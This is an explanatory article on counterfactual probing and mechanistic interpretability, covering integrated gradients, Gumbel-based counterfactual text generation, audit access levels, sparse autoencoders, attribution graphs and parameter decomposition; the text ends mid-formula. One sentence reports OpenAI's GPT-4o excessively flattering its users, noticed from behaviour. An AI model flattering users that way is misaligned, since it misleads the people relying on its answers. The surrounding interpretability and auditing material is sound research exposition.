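# Counterfactual probing: understanding a neural network by varying one input instead of reading its weights

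## The argument for querying a network instead of reading its weights

Counterfactual probing is a way to study how a trained neural network handles a single input. The investigator systematically varies that input, runs the original and the changed versions through the network, and compares the outputs. This explains the network's behavior in terms of the input (these pixels raised the score, that word had no effect) rather than the network's internal numbers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gave the reasons for this approach in one short paragraph of *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. The three worked at Google and wanted a tool that people could use to find faults in a network without knowing the details of its construction.

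### A network with one neuron

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, into one or more output numbers. It is made of neurons, each of which multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network gives the right outputs on many examples. The weights and biases then stay fixed.

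Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network so small that one can follow all of it:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The network takes one number, x, as input. Its single neuron has weight −1 and bias 1, so it computes ReLU(1 − x), and the network outputs 1 minus the result. A neuron's value for a given input is called its activation. When x = 0, the activation is 1 and the output is 0. When x = 2, the sum inside the neuron is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 1. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in the input, is 1 for every x below 1 and 0 for every x above 1. The flattening of the output above x = 1 is called saturation.

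Suppose we are studying the input x = 2. The gradient there is 0, which wrongly suggests that x doesn't affect the output. Feeding in 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 gives 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. From these outputs, someone who hasn't seen the weights can tell that, over this range, the output equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1.

Reading the weights is just as easy in a network that small. The main network in the 2016 paper, however, has 22 layers. It is an image classifier, codenamed Inception, that takes in 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and puts out 1,000 scores, one for each class of object. Its last step, the softmax, turns raw scores z into positive shares that add up to one, using the formula exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). The gradient of one such score is a list of 150,528 rates, one for each number in the input.

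### The argument of 2016

The paragraph carries the label "Rationale" and stands in section 2.3 of *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. By that point Sundararajan and colleagues have shown that Inception saturates: as an image brightens from black, the score of its top class flattens well before full brightness. They have proposed looking at the gradients of darkened copies of the image, and they owe the reader a reason why darkened copies should explain anything about the original. The first thing one might try, they write, is to examine the network as one would examine code that a person wrote. They judge this hard. Instead they probe the network with several altered inputs, "hoping to trigger all the internal workings of the network". As numbered premises, the argument runs like this:

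1. A network spreads its computation over many neurons, so reading it like a program is hard.
2. Varied inputs related to the example under study set off the internal workings that matter for that example.
3. The network's responses to those inputs, taken together, summarise what it does with the example.
4. The input is human-understandable, so a summary in terms of the input is human-understandable too.

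If all four hold, one can understand how the network handles the example without reading its weights. The paper concludes only that one can gain "some understanding" without detailed knowledge of the implementation.

Premise 1 gives the motive for querying. If someone found a quick way to read weights, querying would still work but would be less needed. The argument depends on premises 2 and 3, and the paragraph gives them little support. It presents premise 2 as a hope, and in a stronger form than the argument needs. Explaining the network's response to one photograph of a camera doesn't require activating the parts that respond only to dogs, so the version above covers only the workings that matter. This weaker version is still hard to verify, because an investigator who never looks inside the network has no direct way to check which workings matter or whether the chosen inputs have activated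 them all.

On premise 3, the paragraph adds that gradients help because backpropagation, the procedure for computing them, passes back through the whole network and so gives an aggregate view of what the neurons compute. Any summary still leaves something out, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge one omission. If a molecule binds to its target only when it has both certain atoms and certain bonds, a list with one score per feature cannot show that both are required.

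The paragraph explicitly states premise 4 as an assumption. A photograph is an understandable input, but the premise also requires the summary to be understandable, and an understandable input doesn't guarantee that. For example, anyone can understand each score in a list of 150,528 pixel scores, but the list is too long to take in unless someone turns it into a picture.

Sundararajan and colleagues soon dropped the paragraph, and in 2017 they argued instead from axioms, which are properties that any method for dividing credit among input features should have. They could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between artifacts of the altered data, faults in the network and faults in the method. This bears directly on premise 3. When a score drops after someone blacks out some pixels, the pixels may have mattered, or the training data may have contained no such images. The 2017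 paper keeps one part of the earlier reasoning, that people assign blame to a cause by considering what would have happened without it.

### What counts as a counterfactual input

Let F be the trained network, with its weights fixed, and let x be the example under study. A counterfactual input is an input x′ that the investigator makes from x by a change that he or she can state exactly, and then gives to the same F. What one learns lies in the comparison of F(x′) with F(x). In 2016 the change was to multiply every pixel by the same factor α, so that the family of varied inputs was

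{αx : 0 ≤ α ≤ 1}

One family of counterfactual inputs ranges from a black image, the baseline that represents the absence of information, to the original photograph. Swapping a name in a prompt or blacking out one region of a picture also produces counterfactual inputs.

The definition doesn't require the new input to be close to the old one, the output to change, or anyone to know the correct output. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the areas to the left of and above a reflex camera, the score for "reflex camera" went from 0.9938 to 0.9966. The tiny change showed that those areas did not matter, although the gradients at the original image had highlighted them. The new input also doesn't have to be something that could exist. In another test, Sundararajan and colleagues scaled down the description of a molecule, in which zeros and ones record the type of each atom. They concede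 that the scaled versions describe no valid molecule, but argue that the network can still process the numbers.

Several neighbouring ideas share the name or the technique. The best known is the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed for people on the receiving end of automated decisions. Their example is an applicant whom a bank refuses a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. An ideal explanation of this kind changes the facts as little as possible while still changing the decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the search for it as a minimisation over x′ of

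d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

Here d measures how far the input has moved, d′ measures how far the output still is from the desired output y, and λ sets the balance between the two. The search starts from a desired output and finds the input, so the figure of £45,000 is unknown until the search ends. With counterfactual inputs, the investigator chooses the changes first, say incomes from zero to £60,000 in steps of £5,000, and records the outputs. Wachter and colleagues want to help the applicant contest the decision or change what led to it, and they hold that this requires no account of the algorithm's internal logic. In the 2016 argument, the purpose of counterfactual inputs is to obtain such an account, at least in outline.

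An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the network gets it wrong. The minimisation that produces a counterfactual explanation can also produce an adversarial example, so some researchers treat the two as the same thing. Freiesleben finds two differences. The network must misclassify an adversarial example, judged by its true label, but may well classify a counterfactual explanation correctly. A counterfactual explanation must also be as close to the original input as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. In his version of the loan case, an applicant gets the loan if she earns €5,000 more and has one fewer outstanding loan. She also gets it if she enters two more pets than she owns, but then she has tricked the system. An adversarial example made from x by a known change is also a counterfactual input in the sense above, but most counterfactual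 inputs are not adversarial.

A test set also needs only queries, but it measures how often the network is right across many separate examples with known answers. A family of varied inputs is built around one example, needs no known answers, and shows which features of that example affect the network's output. A test score can miss this, because a network can score well even if it recognised a particular camera by its strap.

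### Counterfactuals that hold the randomness fixed

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work supplies much of the vocabulary of causal inference, uses "counterfactual" more strictly. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) describe his three levels of causal reasoning in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Association concerns what goes together in the data. Intervention means changing something and observing what happens in general. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened on one past occasion if one thing had been different and everything else, including chance, had been the same.

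For an image classifier like Inception, the last two levels are the same. The same image always gives the same score, so there is no randomness to hold fixed, and running the network on a changed image also answers the strict question. The two levels differ for a language model that samples its words. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate component, the sampler, draws one at random.

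*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's answer about its favourite colour to illustrate the problem. The model first answers blue, the colour of the sea. Changing "blue" to "purple" and regenerating the rest with fresh random draws produces text that thanks the user for asking. The new colour cannot be given as the reason, because fresh draws after an unchanged "blue" produce the same thanks. When the original draws are replayed after "purple", the answer mentions lavender, and the edit alone accounts for the change from sea to lavender.

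Replaying the draws requires a description of the sampler that separates chance from computation, which the Gumbel-max construction provides. Oberst and Sontag turned this construction into a causal model in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), and both groups working on language models adopted their model. For each token v, the sampler draws a random number gᵥ from the Gumbel distribution, whose values fall below s with probability exp(−exp(−s)). It then picks the token with the largest ℓᵥ + gᵥ, where ℓᵥ is the network's raw score for token v.

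This procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The density for token v landing at s while all the others stay below s is exp(ℓᵥ − s) · exp(−Z · exp(−s)), where Z is the sum of exp(ℓ) over the whole vocabulary, and integrating over s gives exp(ℓᵥ) / Z. The model's observable behaviour therefore doesn't change, but all the randomness now comes from the numbers g, so fixing them determines the text. The counterfactual text is what the model produces when a word is changed and g is kept the same.

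For example, suppose token A has probability 0.6, token B has 0.4, and the sampler picked A. Then g for A minus g for B must have exceeded log(0.4/0.6), about −0.41. If an edit to the prompt shifts the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same difference only has to exceed log(0.3/0.7), about −0.85, so A is certain to be picked again. Fresh draws would give B 30% of the time. If the edit had instead shifted the probabilities to 0.5 each, A would have been picked again in five cases out of six. In general, another token can replace the original only if the edit raised its probability relative to the original's, a property called counterfactual stability.

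Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every step. Reusing the random seed is not enough, because the edited run starts from a text with a different number of tokens, so its draws no longer line up with the original ones. For text whose draws nobody recorded, Ravfogel and colleagues infer plausible draws from the text itself. They sample a plausible value for the winning total, sample totals below it for all the other tokens, and subtract the raw scores to get the draws. Many sets of draws fit the same text, so this method gives a range of possible counterfactual texts. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the construction to student writing. It changes the target score in the prompt and reuses the draws so that the new text stays similar to the old one.

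The strict version, which replays the same draws, supports conclusions that fresh draws do not. Chatzi and colleagues had the model Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, then renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and replayed the draws. The new story matches the original word for word for a while, then departs from it. Lyra loses everything, while Maeve gets her lost love back. Since the draws were the same, only the name can account for the difference. Chatzi and colleagues also had the model invent census records, in which women and men had the same median income. When they switched a person's sex and replayed the draws, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell and most women's stayed the same or rose, which a comparison of the two medians would have missed.

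The first of two objections to the construction is that the Gumbel sampler is one choice among many. Another sampler might divide a line from 0 to 1 into stretches, each as long as one token's probability, and pick the token where a random point falls. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, in that order along the line, a point at 0.65 picks B. After an edit that changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the same point picks C. The Gumbel sampler would have kept B, because neither A nor C became more probable relative to B. Both samplers produce the same probabilities before and after the edit, so no amount of output data can distinguish them, but they can give different answers about what would have happened. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this problem by building the Gumbel sampler into the model they study. Ravfogel and colleagues infer the draws afterwards, so they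 have to assume the Gumbel sampler, which they justify by its long use in research on human choice.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that the construction favours the same token even where its meaning has changed. In their imagined text game, a model picks option 2, which means hiding from a bear. In the counterfactual scene, the animal is a lion and option 2 means facing it. Replaying the draws makes option 2 more likely, though a sensible answer would still be cautious. They propose holding fixed a description of the action, such as "cautious", instead of the token. The objection seems right wherever tokens are arbitrary labels, but it has less force for ordinary prose.

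An investigator who only wants to know how an edit to the input shifts the network's output probabilities can compare those probabilities directly, without sampling any output. The probabilities are fixed for a given text, so the comparison involves no chance.

### What "not reading the weights" means

An investigator may have access to a network's outputs, gradients, activations or weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts this access into three levels, using terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending in inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities behind sampled words. White-box access covers everything, including weights, gradients and the ability to train the network further. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous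 Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same three levels for outside evaluators of the most capable models.

Casper and colleagues classify a method by what someone has to hand over to the investigator. By that standard the 2016 method is white-box, since it uses gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless call it black-box, because they classify methods by how much the investigator must know about the network's insides and whether the result depends on them. They reserve "whitebox" for rivals such as DeepLift, which passes the score back through the layers by its own rules and requires knowledge of the architecture and the activations.

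The one-neuron network illustrates the second criterion. Doubling the neuron's weight and bias and halving the factor after it gives g(x) = 1 − ½ · ReLU(2 − 2x). This network is functionally equivalent to the original because its output is the same for every x.

| What the investigator obtains | Network f at x = 0.5 | Twin g at x = 0.5 | Access level in Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 0.5 | black-box |
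| Gradient | 1 | 1 | white-box |
| Activation | 0.5 | 1 | grey-box or white-box |
| Weight and bias of the neuron | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 | white-box |

f and g have the same outputs and gradients but different activations and weights. The computer still uses the weights to get the gradient. By the chain rule, it multiplies the rate at the output by the rate at the neuron, which gives (−1) × (−1) for f and (−½) × (−2) for g. Both products are 1, so the internal differences cancel. One could estimate the gradient from outputs alone, by nudging one input number at a time and dividing the change in the score by the size of the nudge. For a single Inception image, that would take 150,528 extra queries instead of one pass of backpropagation. It would also require the numerical score, and many services return only a label or text. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that estimate gradients from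 many queries in this way as inefficient.

"Not reading the weights" therefore means that the investigator never assigns a meaning to a particular weight or neuron, and that the result would be the same for any functionally equivalent network. The investigator may still need access to the weights. A customer who only receives text from a language model through a company's interface can edit prompts but cannot compute gradients. The customer also cannot scale a word down towards zero as Sundararajan and colleagues did, because that requires changing the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network.

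The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box do not have settled meanings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, uses "grey-box access" to mean access to a deployment's records, such as logs, prompts and traces of tool calls, but not to the model's internals. An investigator with this access could change one sentence in a logged prompt and rerun it without seeing any activations, provided the model was still available to query.

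## Distributed computation and how far weights can be read

Premise 1 of the 2016 argument is that a network spreads its computation over many neurons, which makes it hard to read like a program. Sundararajan and colleagues reach it by analogy, arguing that networks perform distributed reasoning "just as" they use distributed representations, such as embeddings. Their paragraph gives no example of such reasoning and doesn't describe any attempt to read it, though researchers have made many attempts since then.

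### Local and distributed representation

The terms "local" and "distributed" come from connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local if it uses one unit for each thing represented. A local network has a chimpanzee unit, and a reader can follow that unit's connections to find out what the network stores about chimpanzees. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

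A distributed representation also spreads each fact across many weights. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, training changes many weights by a small amount each. The pattern for gorillas uses many of the same units, so the network also becomes more likely to represent gorillas as liking onions. Hinton and colleagues count this automatic generalisation among the main virtues of distributed representations. The same overlap makes the weights hard to read, because no single weight stores the fact about chimpanzees, and the weights that store part of it also store parts of many other facts.

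Hinton and colleagues expected a network to have separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structure, with representations mixed together inside each module. They described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". If this is right, it should be easier to find where a network does something than to find out how it does it.

### A sum and a difference

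Suppose two neurons have activations u = a + b and v = a − b, where a and b are the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture. Neither neuron represents a or b alone. With a = 3 and b = 1, u is 4 and v is 2. Swapping the two halves changes v to −2 but leaves u at 4, so the swap can't be detected from u alone. With a = 5 and b = 3, v is 2 again, the same as for the first picture, even though both halves are brighter.

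Switching off one neuron is not much more informative. Setting u to zero for the first picture makes the activations 0 and 2, the same as a = 1 and b = −1 would give. Both quantities have changed, and b is now negative, which a brightness cannot be.

Taken together, however, the two neurons give both quantities exactly:

a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2

This is a change of basis, which expresses the same two numbers along different axes. It makes the weights readable too. If a later neuron gives u the weight p and v the weight q, it computes

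pu + qv = (p + q)a + (p − q)b

The later neuron uses only the left half of the picture, since its weights in the new basis are 3 and 0. Its original weights of 1.5 and 1.5 make it look as if it used both halves.

The recovery fails if a ReLU has already acted on v. The pictures with a = 1, b = 3 and with a = 0, b = 4 would then both give 4 and 0. But the later layers would also receive the same values for both pictures, so the reader misses no information that those layers could use.

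Distribution therefore makes reading harder but not impossible. The example is easy because we know which mixtures the neurons hold, but we don't know this in advance for a trained layer with hundreds or thousands of neurons. One way to find the mixtures is to guess a quantity and search for the axes that carry it, using interchange interventions, which swap activations between two inputs. Another is to search for good axes without guessing a quantity first.

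### More features than neurons

An internal feature is a quantity that a network stores in its activations, unlike an input feature such as a pixel. If a layer stores no more internal features than it has neurons, a change of basis can separate the features. Many researchers think that layers in language models store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. This would help explain why most neurons in these models respond to several unrelated things.

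Three features can share two neurons if each has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. Let the directions be (1, 0) for a, (−½, √3/2) for b and (−½, −√3/2) for c. Projecting the activations onto a feature's direction and setting negative results to zero gives the reading for that feature. If a = 1 and the others are 0, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If a = b = 1, the activations are (½, √3/2), and the readings for a and b are each ½ instead of 1. If all three features are 1, the directions cancel and all three readings are 0. No change of basis can fix this in general, since two numbers don't determine three. The scheme works only if the features rarely occur together.

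Computation can share neurons in the same way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a constructed network in which 64 small circuits fit into layers only 21 neurons wide, because only one circuit is active at a time. The analogy in the 2016 paper therefore holds for at least some constructed networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for the directions of internal features. Christopher Potts of Stanford explains how it works in *Methodological disaster zone*, his 2026 annotations to a satirical rap song about the field. Let x be the list of activations at one point in the network under study. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list h, and turns h back into an approximation x′ of x:

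h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x′ = W_D h + b_D

Here f is a ReLU or a similar function, and training sets the weights W and biases b. Training penalises both the difference between x and x′ and the sum of the absolute values in h. The second penalty keeps all but a few entries of h at zero for any one input. Each column of W_D is a candidate direction for a feature, and the matching entry of h measures how strongly that feature is present. A language model usually then writes a label for each entry.

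Potts sees two basic problems. The first is that the penalty makes the reconstruction inexact, and the error can be large. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

The other problem is that the features are not unique. If we replace one entry of h that has the value 2 with two entries that have the same direction and the value 1 each, the reconstruction and the penalty stay the same, but the list contains two features instead of one. We therefore couldn't tell which list is the network's own by improving the fit.

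Potts dates the peak of enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders to between May 2024 and March 2025. In 2026 researchers were still arguing over whether autoencoders steer a model's output better than simpler tools do. Potts estimates that the compute alone for training GemmaScope, a large public set of autoencoders, would cost more than $200,000. The main limitation for premise 1 is that an autoencoder describes activations, so it can show that a layer holds the left half's brightness but not how the weights compute it.

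### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the computation itself in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Like most language models, it is a transformer, which alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) use ordinary neurons to process the information at each position.

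The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which imitates what the MLPs compute. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes it, and Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they add error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder and the MLPs, and they copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. They then calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output, which gives them a graph. They remove the graph's weak links and then group related features by hand.

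When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. It might have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence. The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas, which combines with "capital" to lead to Austin, and also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested the path through Texas in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made it answer Sacramento. They found the California features by running the same analysis on a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which is a counterfactual input in the sense of the 2016 argument.

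These experiments are good evidence that the model represents the state on its way to the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues chose the case because the method worked. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those, the published account covers only a small part of the mechanism. They write that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind answers to even simple prompts. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it is closer to a trace of a single program run than to the source code. Because the method treats attention patterns as fixed, it leaves part of even that run unexplained.

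When the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, according to Lindsey and colleagues. Most of the effort goes into building the transcoder and the interface beforehand.

### Networks trained with few weights

Another approach is to train the network so that it is easier to read. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which the vast majority of the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). For each of several tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense network that predicted text equally well.

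Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many single weights in such networks have an explanation that holds across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero and noted where in a body of text the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python tests to describe those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a test f, they put the weight back only where f holds and measured

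recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE_0)/(CE_∅ − CE_0)

CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the network predicts the next token. CE_0 is its value for the intact network, CE_∅ its value without the weight, and CE_f its value with the weight put back only in the places that f picks out. A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only there. A second measure, the inverse, is computed with the weight put back everywhere else and should be close to 0. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its score reliably averages at least 0.75 on fresh text and f picks out no more than half of all places.

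| Network | Share of weights set to zero in training | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Python model of Gao and colleagues | about 99% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | none | 0.4% |

The results for the two dense models strongly support premise 1 and are its most direct test, at least for someone who wants to read weights one at a time. The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the four networks, because using a different language model to write the tests moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points but never changed the ranking. The tests also cover only nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to the meaning of a passage would fail even if it had a simple role.

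In the sparse networks, a single weight can be more informative than the neuron it feeds. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights matter under their own conditions, such as when the number has one, two or three digits. These descriptions cover when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Training a sparse network also produces a new, readable network without making the existing one any more readable. Gao and colleagues have begun to address this by training a sparse model whose internal representations match those of an existing dense one.

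### Taking trained weights apart

Parameter decomposition works on the weights of an ordinary network after training. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at the company Goodfire, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece measures the incoming activations along one direction, V_c, and outputs the result along another, U_c. In the sum-and-difference example, a piece with V = (1, 1) measures u + v = 2a, so it picks out the left half of the picture even though no single neuron does.

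Countless sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which the network needs as few pieces as possible for any one input. A helper network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. The output should stay nearly the same when each piece is multiplied by any number between its g and 1, so unimportant pieces can be shrunk, removed or kept in any combination. This is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once, because removing two pieces that cancel each other would leave the output unchanged. Checking every combination would take far too long, so training uses random combinations and others chosen to change the output as much as possible.

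Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model of their own with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method split the model into about 10,000 active pieces, of which it needs 205 on average at each position. Many have recognisable roles, including some in the attention layers, which transcoders leave unexplained. One pair of pieces detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". In a step quite close to reading and editing a program, they also used the pieces to change by hand how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected.

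The decomposition is still far from exact. With all the pieces, the model's cross-entropy is 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces whose importance is above zero, it is 2.94, a level the original reached about 12% of the way through training. So some of the pieces rated unimportant do matter. A short search for damaging combinations finds ones that change the output moderately, and a search eight times longer finds ones that destroy it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but they haven't established how much resistance is enough.

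*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a version of the method to Qwen-3-8B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. It ties each piece of the weights to the internal features the piece takes in or puts out, which also narrows the choice between decompositions that would otherwise fit equally well.

### The dispute over ambitious reading

All of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a network has learned from its internals. In December 2025, Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind, one of the field's leading groups, had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team was disappointed by how little progress the ambitious work had made, including its own. Most existing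 techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length.

By that July, when he recorded an interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda had already stopped hoping for full reverse-engineering. He hoped instead to identify 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, and to fill the gaps with other techniques.

Nanda now wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when those fail. He also wants them to test their understanding on concrete tasks, such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers doing this task would vary the input to check what they had learned from the internals.

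The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this biases the competition. Work on internals carries a heavy overhead and still has to beat black-box methods that have none, so only work that improves the metric survives, whether or not it produces understanding. The objection has some force for anyone who wants understanding for its own sake, but it doesn't challenge Nanda's report that a well-equipped team had come no closer than this to a complete reading after years of effort.

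A few months before the announcement, Potts (2025) answered several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. To those who think the project is impossible, Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study. The comparison is only partly convincing. People designed the training procedure but not the mechanisms it produced, which is why Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution. But a researcher can rerun a network exactly and change any number in it, which no biologist can do with an animal.

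Potts concedes that he has no success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped to find the cause or fix it. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for later. In the 2026 annotations, he replies to the DeepMind team that they gave an extremely ambitious goal about four years, when one might expect it to take 40 or even 400. But he accepts that smaller wins make more sense if the aim is safety. Potts and Nanda disagree about how long to keep trying, but neither claims that anyone can read a large model in full today.

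### The form of premise 1 that survives

Distributed computation can sometimes be read, as the two neurons show on paper and the edited emotion predictions show in a trained model. Premise 1 is therefore true only in a narrower sense. In a network trained in the ordinary way, single neurons and weights rarely have a simple meaning, and nobody can yet recover the whole computation of a large model from them. Partial readings are possible, but they take special tools, access to the internals and experiments to check the result. These difficulties justify querying as an easy first step, and as the main option for people who have no access.

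It is not enough to justify treating probing as something done "instead" of reading, as the 2016 paragraph does, because all four reading methods also depend on running networks on many inputs. An autoencoder learns from the activations that a large body of text produces, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe a weight only by finding the places in a text where it mattered. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise define a piece's importance separately for each input. Researchers using these methods still have to choose inputs that bring out the workings of interest, so the problem that premise 2 raises for querying applies to reading too.

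## Scaling one input and adding up the gradients

The 2016 paragraph defended a particular method, which grew out of a failure with the photograph of the reflex camera. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to know which pixels had led Inception to its answer. They began with a common approach, which is to take the gradient of the class score at the photograph and give each pixel the importance

|∂F/∂R| + |∂F/∂G| + |∂F/∂B|

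Here F is the score, and R, G and B are the pixel's red, green and blue values. Most of the pixels rated important were to the left of the camera or above it. If Inception had relied on those areas, blacking them out should have lowered the score, but it rose from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the gradient was a bad measure of what Inception relied on. The gradient at the blacked-out image was no better, since most of its high values were still outside the camera.

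### Saturation

The one-neuron network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has the same problem at x = 2, where the gradient is 0 although the whole output comes from x.

To test whether Inception saturates in the same way, Sundararajan and colleagues picked 30 random images from ImageNet, the labelled photographs that Inception had learned from. For each image, they raised the brightness factor α from 0 to 1 and recorded the score of its top class. All 30 curves flattened, most of them at about α = 0.2, a fifth of full brightness.

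The curves flattened even for images whose final score was well below 1, and the raw scores that go into the softmax flattened too, so the softmax's upper limit of 1 doesn't explain the flattening on its own. The activations inside the network followed the same pattern. In one deep layer with 50,176 neurons, the activations for an image at more than 60% of its brightness had almost the same proportions as those for the full image (a cosine distance below 0.01, where 0 means identical proportions).

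This surprised them, because flat stretches make a network hard to train, yet Inception was accurate. They hypothesized, but did not test, that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well, which leaves the image far from the boundary between classes.

### Interior gradients

If the score hardly changes above α = 0.2, most of what distinguishes the photograph from a black image takes effect at lower brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore took the gradients of all the darkened copies, which they call interior gradients:

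{∇F(αx) : 0 ≤ α ≤ 1}

Here ∇F(αx) is the gradient for each input number at the copy αx. For the camera photograph, the pixels on the camera had the highest gradients at low α, and the region above the camera gained importance as α rose. The gradients were far larger at low α and nearly zero at high α, so the misleading picture at full brightness came from gradients that corresponded to almost no change in the score.

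They joined the pictures for successive values of α into an animation and speculated from it that Inception first recognises distinctive features to make an initial prediction, then refines that prediction using weaker patterns. But Inception processes each image in a single pass, and α is not time. The animation shows the order in which patterns start to affect the score as brightness increases, which needn't match any order of steps inside the network.

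### Integrated gradients

To get a single number for each feature, Sundararajan and colleagues added up the gradients along the way. Let x′ be the baseline and x the example under study. The share, or attribution, of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the example as α goes from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, x′ = 0 and the points are the darkened copies αx. The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line. Multiplying it by the feature's change from the baseline turns a rate into an amount, just as multiplying average speed by time gives distance.

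For the one-neuron network with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is ½. Multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives 1, so the method attributes the whole output to x.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

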